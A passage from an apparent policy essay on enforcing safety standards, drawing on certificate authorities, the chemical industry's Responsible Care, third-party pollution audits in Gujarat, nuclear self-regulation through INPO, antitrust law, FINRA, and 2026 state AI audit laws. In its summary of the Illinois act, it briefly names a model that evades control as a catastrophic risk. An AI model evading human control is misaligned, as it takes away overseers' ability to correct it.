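At least six issuers that had voted no in 2019 voted yes in 2025, among them GoDaddy and GlobalSign. Three more, including Entrust, moved from no to abstaining. The votes alone don't show why, but automatic renewal may have made short lifetimes easier to accept, or issuers may have expected the browsers to impose them anyway. TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. It warned, in a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, that some websites might give up encryption if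 they could not automate renewal.

Browser makers can impose some rules without winning a Forum vote. Google says that neither it nor anyone else can exempt an issuer from the Forum's rules, but it adds stricter ones of its own. From September 2027, for example, Chrome will accept at most two root certificates from each issuer. DigiCert is reorganising its certificates for all customers to fit that limit, which the Forum never voted on.

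### When a gatekeeper enforces a rule

A gatekeeper is a party that can shut a firm out of something it needs if the firm doesn't comply with the gatekeeper's rule. Whether the rule works depends on what the firm expects to lose and whether the gatekeeper is willing to shut it out.

Suppose it costs a merchant $200,000 a year to meet PCI DSS, and the bank fines it $5,000 a month if it doesn't. The merchant saves $140,000 by paying the fine. Now suppose the ability to take cards is worth $5 million a year to the merchant, and there is a 10% chance of losing it for a year. The expected loss is $500,000, so complying is cheaper. In general, a firm that looks only at its own costs will comply if

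$$d \times A > C$$

where $d$ is the chance that the gatekeeper detects the breach and cuts the firm off, $A$ is the value of access and $C$ is the cost of complying. Browsers have kept both $d$ and $A$ high for certificate issuers. Card companies control something just as valuable to merchants, but the low rate of full compliance suggests that many merchants don't expect to lose it.

| | Card payments | Website certificates |
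|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule | Many banks, on behalf of a few card companies | A few browser makers |
| How breaches come to light | Questionnaires, assessors' reports and thefts | Public certificates, logs, audits and incident reports |
| What the enforcer loses by acting | A paying customer | Very little, while other issuers can take over |
| What it loses by being lax | Possible fines from the card companies | The safety of its own users |

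The number of gatekeepers matters because a firm with several to choose from can look for a more lenient one. Merchants can do this with banks. But a certificate issuer that loses Chrome's trust can't make up for it by finding another browser, because its customers need their websites to work for visitors who use Chrome.

Violations are easier to detect with certificates because a website has to show its certificate to every visitor. A merchant handles card data inside its own systems, so a bank mostly has to rely on what the merchant or an assessor reports.

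Certificate issuers and browser makers also have different incentives, because website owners pay the issuers, while browser makers answer to the people who browse. Mozilla had a direct interest in DigiNotar's failures because the false certificates put its users and one of its websites at risk. The standard thus protected the gatekeeper's own users, even though they had no dealings with the issuer. Any gatekeeper for AI, whether a cloud firm or an insurer, would need a similar reason to care about people who are not party to the sale.

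The same conditions make a gatekeeper hard to challenge. An issuer can't easily go elsewhere if a browser maker treats it unfairly, and Chrome's policy leaves decisions about the root store to Google's "sole discretion". Public incident reports and published reasons let outsiders criticise a removal, but the policy gives them no power to reverse it.

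## Why safety standards do not enforce themselves

Few safety standards have a gatekeeper as strong as browser makers are for certificate issuers. Without one, each firm may leave the safety work to its rivals, even when all would gain if everyone did it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to run a safety test before releasing a model. The test costs 3, in arbitrary units. An accident at either company would damage public trust in both, so each test is worth 2 to the developer that runs it and 2 to its rival. The table shows each developer's net result, with the first developer's listed first.

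| | Second developer tests | Second developer doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| First developer tests | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First developer doesn't test | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both developers test, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one tests, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 and its rival gets 2 without testing. Whatever its rival does, a developer gets 1 more by skipping the test. So neither tests and both get 0, although both would get 1 if both tested.

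Now add a penalty $F$ for not testing. A developer that skips the test gets $2 - F$ if its rival tests and $-F$ if it doesn't, compared with 1 and −1 for testing. Testing is better in both cases when

$$F > 1$$

The penalty only has to exceed the developer's net loss from running the test. With a penalty of 1.5, both developers test, so neither is penalized. If skipped tests are detected only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2.

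A compatibility standard needs no penalty to enforce it. Suppose adopting a common file format costs each of two firms 3, and the format is worth 5 to each if both use it and nothing if only one does. Once its rival has adopted the format, a firm gains 2 by joining and nothing by staying out. The firms may still argue about which format to use, but after they settle on one, neither wants to leave.

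Developers that deal with each other for years might manage without a formal penalty. Suppose they play the testing game every year, and each keeps testing until the other skips a test, then stops for good. A developer that skips gets 2 this year and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps testing gets 1 every year. If a payoff due next year is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the same payoff today, testing is at least as good when

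$$\frac{1}{1-\delta} \geq 2, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{2}$$

Two developers can try to keep each other testing by each threatening to stop if the other does. Most firms value next year's profit at well over half of this year's, so this threat seems strong enough to work, provided each developer can see whether the other really tested. The threat is much harder to use among a hundred firms, because stopping all testing to punish one of them hurts everyone else.

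Even a perfectly enforced agreement between the developers would leave some useful tests undone. Suppose each run of a more thorough test costs the developer running it 5, and is worth 2 to each developer and 10 to people outside the industry. The total benefit of each run would be 14, but if both developers ran the test, each would gain 4 and spend 5, so they would have no reason to include it in their standard. An industry body can stop its members from free-riding on each other, but someone else has to represent people outside the industry.

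### Boilers and electrical goods

Insurers and state governments enforced safety standards for steam boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code in the 1910s, and many states later wrote it into law. Because insurance companies had to pay for explosions, they employed engineers to inspect the boilers they covered. An owner who ignored the code could therefore lose both the insurance and the legal right to run the boiler.

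Fire insurers had a similar reason to support Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Manufacturers pay for UL's tests, but retailers, insurers and local building inspectors look for its mark. A manufacturer without the mark may have trouble selling its products, even if buyers know nothing about wiring.

Boiler explosions became much rarer during the twentieth century. The code probably helped, but steel, welding and automatic controls also improved, and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, so it is impossible to tell from the decline alone how much the code contributed. A better test would compare firms that follow a standard with similar firms that don't, and the American chemical industry made such a comparison possible.

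### Responsible Care

King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. During that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the companies shared a reputation, like the two developers in the game.

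In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, process safety, transport and relations with neighbours. The codes set no targets for reducing pollution. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

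Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held back partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish each other.

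Economists would predict that such a programme attracts firms that want a good reputation without doing the work. Other scholars thought it could still succeed, because executives might shame laggards at meetings, companies might start to see pollution differently, and engineers might learn from each other. King and Lenox tested which effect was stronger.

The study used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals each year. The sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

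A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

$$E = \sum_c w_c e_c$$

Here $e_c$ is the pounds of chemical $c$ that a facility released in a year. The weight $w_c$ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest accidental spill that the company has to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that level.

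Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members began to improve faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that outside critics may have turned their attention to non-members.

The result was less clear when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. The effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore claim only that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress. Total emissions in the industry, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly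 half over the period.

#### Choosing to join

Members chose to join, so they may have differed from other firms in ways the data didn't capture. A simple comparison of the two groups would understate the programme's benefit if firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and overstate it if they were about to clean up anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by using the fact that a firm joins with all its plants at once. Suppose pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join. If it joins, its Louisiana plant also enters the programme, for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. This kind of variation let them estimate how membership affected plants whose own pollution hadn't influenced the decision to join.

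In a sample of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In several versions of the analysis, member firms' plants had 7–9% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable non-member plants, which would cancel more than a year of the industry's usual progress. With a larger sample of 3,278 plants, the two researchers later estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average.

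The method works only if pressure at one plant does not directly affect pollution at another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, the estimates would make Responsible Care look better than it was. But if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the researchers would attribute to the programme pollution that it did not cause. The evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

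#### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers reached a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate.

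The size of the effect remains uncertain because the two estimates, 15% and 69%, are far apart, but both methods show an effect in the same direction. Even on the smaller estimate, the accidents prevented would have cost $180 million a year.

The game offers one explanation for why accidents fell while pollution did not. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and stops production, so companies already have good reasons to prevent explosions, and a code that tells them how may be all they need. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people who live nearby, while a company that cuts them pays the whole cost. On this reading, Responsible Care helped companies prevent accidents they already wanted to avoid, but did not make them cut emissions when doing so was against their financial interest.

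#### Adding an outside check

The industry did respond to criticism. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

King, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), says effective programmes have an outside force to discipline members and an impartial way to check compliance, often through third parties. However, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party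 certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period.

Neither study rules out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are hard to study because they are rare. Still, both are evidence that an outside certificate is not enough to fix a weak programme. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing waste without requiring the company to produce less waste.

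### Who pays the auditor

In most markets for third-party audits, the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives the report. An auditor that finds too many problems may not be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

Researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured emissions three times a year and sent a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

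Everyone involved nevertheless told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and audit prices supported this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the measurements.

The trial included 473 plants, about half of which the researchers picked at random for a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

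- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

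Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of readings for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit. The engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors who invented readings would have had reason to choose numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low.

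Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them. Their incentives, rather than their honesty or skill, must account for much of the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut their pollution the most. Accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

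Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. They argue that the changes depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business, even with occasional checks. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Two conditions in Gujarat would be hard to reproduce for AI. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same method and expect a similar number, so an inaccurate report stood out. The regulator could also shut a plant down, so its owner had a reason to care about the report's findings.

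### Certificates and the firms that seek them

ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001, sets no limit on emissions. Duflo and colleagues list it among the standards whose auditors depend on the firms they audit. Given the results from Gujarat and the chemical industry, one might expect an ISO 14001 certificate to mean very little.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), however, found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* that facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than facilities without one, even after adjusting for past emissions and past compliance with the law. They studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act.

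Selection is again the main difficulty. Suppose well-run plants would cut emissions by 10% in any case and badly run plants by 2%. If the well-run plants get certified and the badly run ones don't, certified plants will cut emissions by 8 percentage points more than the rest even if the certificate changes nothing. Potoski and Prakash had no equivalent of the random assignment in Gujarat. They tried to correct for selection, but any correction depends on finding a factor that affects whether a plant seeks a certificate but is otherwise unrelated to its emissions.

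If a certificate only identifies plants that were already well run, a buyer who wants a clean supplier can still rely on it. But a government that requires every plant to get one would be disappointed, because the badly run plants would then have certificates too.

The difference from Responsible Care may also lie in who joined. Chemical companies joined Responsible Care by belonging to their trade association, which also lobbied for them, and the programme attracted firms that polluted more than their peers. A facility seeking ISO 14001 certification has to pay for an audit of its own management, so a badly run facility has less reason to apply. These differences in who joined could explain the results even if the standard itself changed no one's behaviour.

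### Nuclear operators and their institute

American nuclear power companies went much further than the chemical industry. After a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel President Carter had set up (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

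INPO monitors operating data from each plant and sends peer-review teams to inspect it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, describes INPO as having ample authority to press individual members to change. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that Nieh earlier spent more than a year at INPO on loan from his employer, which makes him well informed but not entirely detached.

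Insurance gives members one reason to accept this scrutiny. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, claims that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points out that under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the plants in effect insure each other. Because an operator may have to help pay for a rival's accident, it has an interest in how the rival runs its plant.

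INPO's members have another reason to comply, because they know it can pass its findings to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC could then make its own inspection. In one case the NRC ordered a shutdown, a penalty INPO could not have imposed itself. The chemical association had no comparable threat when a member ignored its codes.

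Operators also gain directly from much of what INPO recommends. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. In the game, a rule that prevents shutdowns saves operators part of what it costs them to comply, so a smaller penalty is enough to enforce it.

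The industry was also unusually easy to organise. INPO had only 27 members at the time of the NRC's report. King and Lenox, drawing on Joseph Rees's detailed study of INPO, add that government regulation limited competition between those members. One utility rarely won customers from another by spending less on safety.

The United States has had no reactor accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since INPO began, but it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because every plant joined and there are no outsiders to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this as a general problem with programmes in concentrated industries, and it was one reason they studied chemicals instead. Place himself says, in American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit for the industry's improvement.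 The evidence for INPO is therefore weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care, even though INPO's design is much stronger.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered whether offshore drillers should set up a similar institute. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any new body would have to come in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported.

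INPO now faces a test because dozens of companies, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

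Many of these companies have only designs so far, and they may join when they need insurance. But their hesitation shows how much INPO relies on conditions it doesn't control. A newcomer with no operating plant has little to lose from an emergency shutdown and may see INPO as more bureaucracy. Meanwhile, the NRC is planning fewer inspections at existing plants, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on the threat of federal inspection, the NRC could weaken it by cutting inspections too far.

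## Legal backing for private standards, and its limits

American nuclear operators follow their institute's advice partly because a federal regulator can shut down their plants. Legislatures and regulators can similarly back other private standards without writing the technical rules themselves. Courts have attached conditions to that backing, and antitrust law limits how a standards body and its members may use it.

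### Routes from a private document to the law

The most direct way to give a private standard legal force is to name it in a statute or regulation and require people to follow it, as many American states did with the boiler code. If the law names the 2025 edition, a later correction has no legal force until somebody amends the law. If it names whatever edition is latest, a private committee can change people's legal duties by voting. American federal agencies may adopt only a specific edition, so some of their regulations cite standards that engineers replaced long ago.

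The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that declines must explain why to the White House budget office. That office expects a consensus body to be open to participants, balance their interests, follow due process, allow appeals and decide by consensus. Agencies may use standards from a consortium that lacks some of these features, but they have no duty to prefer them.

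The European Union goes further. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains that under the New Approach, which dates from 1985, directives set only the essential requirements for a product and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard and, if satisfied with the result, cites it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. For example, the law presumes that a toy maker who follows a harmonised standard meets the safety requirements it covers. The maker can use another method, but then has to show without that presumption that the toy meets the requirements. The EU's AI Act relies on the same arrangement, although its standards are late.

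World Trade Organization (WTO) rules can lead countries to adopt standards they had no part in writing. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard if one exists. The government may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate goal, such as protecting health. The agreement doesn't require any government to regulate.

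### Whether a consortium can write an international standard

The trade agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards. The last column below gives a rough judgement of how well a consortium with paid membership would meet them.

| Principle | What it asks for | Paid-membership consortium |
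|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public notice of new work, and time to comment on drafts | Can comply by publishing its drafts |
| Openness | Membership open without discrimination to relevant bodies from at least all WTO members | Fails if it admits members by invitation; doubtful if fees are high |
| Impartiality and consensus | No privileges for particular suppliers, countries or regions | Doubtful if the largest payers get guaranteed seats |
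| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet regulatory and market needs | Often does well |
| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work | Doubtful if firms set it up to compete with one |
| Development dimension | Help for developing countries to take part | Needs lower fees or paid travel |

The WTO's Appellate Body applied the openness principle in a 2012 ruling on the United States' "dolphin-safe" label for tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based the label on a definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. The judges ruled that the definition was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation. Standards from an invitation-only consortium would probably be rejected as international standards for the same reason.

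Charging a fee need not disqualify a consortium, since ISO's members pay dues too. The W3C has a reasonable case because it takes members from anywhere, charges small ones less and asks the public to review its drafts. The Agentic AI Foundation would find it harder to show impartiality because it guarantees some board seats, although its projects write the specifications, not its board.

The EU's regulation on standardisation recognises only ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international standards bodies. A consortium can still have a text it wrote itself published as an ISO/IEC standard by submitting the finished version to those two bodies, as the Linux Foundation did with OpenChain.

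### Court review and free access

Courts may treat a private body's standards as law if those standards have legal effects. In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland, which cracked because of poor material under the floors. The repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The company sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. Their contract called for stone that met an Irish standard, which adopted a European harmonised one, as RENFORCE Blog (2017) explains.

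In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case referred by Ireland's Supreme Court, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it could interpret a standard written by a private body. It held that the standard was part of EU law because it implemented a directive, the Commission had requested it and published its reference, and following it had legal consequences.

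Under the same ruling, the harmonised standard did not bind the Irish court on how or when to test the stone, and the presumption of conformity did not decide whether the stone was fit for its purpose under Irish sales law. A firm can therefore follow a harmonised standard and still lose a lawsuit over the product.

In *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, Cuccuru expects the ruling to draw European courts further into technical standardisation. The ruling also gave the Commission more reason to check standards closely before citing them, and industry groups have since complained about delays. Before the ruling, Medzmariashvili had questioned in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?* how publishers could keep using copyright to charge people for reading harmonised standards if those standards were part of the law.

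That question reached the Court of Justice in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and an Irish group called Right to Know. They had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on the safety of toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this public interest outweighed the commercial one. It did not decide whether harmonised standards can be copyrighted.

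An American appeals court had reached a similar result in 2023 on different legal grounds. The American Society for Testing and Materials and other bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that regulations refer to. The court held that fair use allows a non-profit to post them.

These rulings threaten the income of bodies that rely partly on sales, such as the IEC. If the most important standards are free to read, firms or governments may have to pay more towards writing them. But free access is especially useful for a safety standard, because the people the standard protects are often not customers and would have little reason to buy a copy.

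### When a competitor uses the committee

A standard can also keep a product off the market, which gives a competitor a reason to misuse the standards committee. This happened at ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, with its boiler code, which 46 states had adopted by the time the resulting case reached the Supreme Court.

McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel, which sold a version with a time delay, won over an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and other executives met the subcommittee's chairman and worked out a question to send to ASME. The chairman then drafted the answer himself, and it went out on ASME's letterhead, implying that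 a cut-off with a time delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

Hydrolevel sued ASME, which argued that it had gained nothing and that the volunteers had acted for their own employers. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Customers had reasonably taken the letter for ASME's opinion, so ASME was liable for what its volunteers did in its name. The majority reasoned that standards bodies are best placed to police their committees and that liability would encourage them to do so.

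The other leading case involved the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many state and local governments adopt. A maker of plastic conduit (the pipe that protects wiring in a building) proposed that the code allow its product. Steel conduit makers, who stood to lose business, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

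None of this broke the association's rules, just as company recruits to a national committee could vote legitimately in the OOXML ballots. Allied Tube argued that it was lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects when the target is a government, and that the code was practically law. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1988, ruling that a private association whose members have a financial interest in the outcome is not a legislature, even if governments routinely adopt its standards. The Court accepted that standards can help competition, but only if the association has procedures that stop self-interested members from biasing the result.

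These two cases give standards bodies a practical reason to keep and follow rules on balance and appeals, because they then have a better defence if an excluded competitor sues.

### What the American statutes protect

A company that wins a private antitrust suit in the United States normally receives three times its losses. Congress worried that the risk of paying these damages discouraged useful cooperation, and reduced that risk in three steps.

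The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than condemn it automatically. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission is liable only for actual damages for the activities it disclosed. Congress extended this treatment to joint production in a 1993 amendment and to standards bodies in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004.

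The 2004 Act defines a standards body by the same features that the White House budget office uses, including openness and balance. It protects the body but not the firms that take part. If a biased standard costs a competitor $10 million, a standards body that had notified the government would owe at most $10 million, while a company that rigged the vote could owe $30 million. This distinction fits Allied Tube, where the members caused the harm.

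A consortium that lacks balance may not qualify under the 2004 Act. Many consortia, including the Open Group, have instead filed notices as joint ventures under the older provisions, which can also protect the participating firms. The protection doesn't cover price fixing or the division of markets, and it doesn't stop the government from suing.

For AI safety, the harder case is an agreement among competitors to delay or withhold a product. In the 1970s, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because a court may not excuse a restraint on the ground that competition itself is harmful. A shared test that any developer can pass is much easier to defend than an agreement that nobody will release a model before a certain date. That difference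 underlies a 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for AI companies.

### FINRA and supervised self-regulation

Congress can give an industry body much more power if a public agency supervises it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The firms it regulates fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

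The law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave and keep trading. FINRA submits each proposed rule to the SEC, which normally asks for public comments before approving or rejecting it. FINRA then inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal a penalty to a FINRA appeals council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

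Expulsion from FINRA puts a brokerage out of business, which is a far stronger threat than any the chemical association used. But in 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the Constitution likely requires a government agency to have the final say before a private body can close a firm.

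FINRA's record is mixed. Its own 2009 review found that its predecessor had received warnings years earlier about Allen Stanford, whose firm sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, considers the fines too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply. The same calculation seems to weaken the card industry's security standard.

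FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. It gained the right to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but Kahn reports that it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, estimated from public records alone that at least 13 deserved the label.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body similar to FINRA for frontier AI. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think this could work but point to several differences between the two cases. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry ones on its board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually change the board's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let AI companies fund shared testing tools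 but not the specifications.

A better board would do less to fix two other differences. A FINRA examiner can compare a broker's trades with a written rule, but there is no settled way yet to measure what a frontier model can do. Test results could also be dangerous, because foreign spies would be interested in a report on how well a model attacks networks.

Congress has used a design for the power grid that is similar to the SEC's oversight of self-regulatory bodies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to approve them before they bind power companies. Congress could therefore choose a supervisor with more technical experience than a financial regulator, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them.

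### State laws on AI auditors and verifiers

Three state laws passed in 2026 regulate or require the work of private auditors, rather than giving one industry body power over its members.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | The state designates expert verifiers, which companies may use if they wish | Auditors must register before checking compliance with state law | The largest frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year |
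| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| Main sanction | A verifier can lose its designation | An auditor can lose its registration | A developer can pay up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

#### Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an audit. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

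The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It addresses catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Most of these risks fall within the narrow sense of AI safety used here.

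Each developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied and examines its internal controls. But the developer chooses its own risk thresholds, so it could adopt a weak framework, follow it perfectly and get a good report. An ISO 9001 certificate has the same limitation. Publication helps somewhat because outsiders can compare different developers' frameworks.

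The Act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including text the developer has removed from its public documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and send it to the state, but may remove trade secrets and security details from both copies.

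These rules don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Neither Illinois nor California requires the safeguards used in the Gujarat trial, such as assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally.

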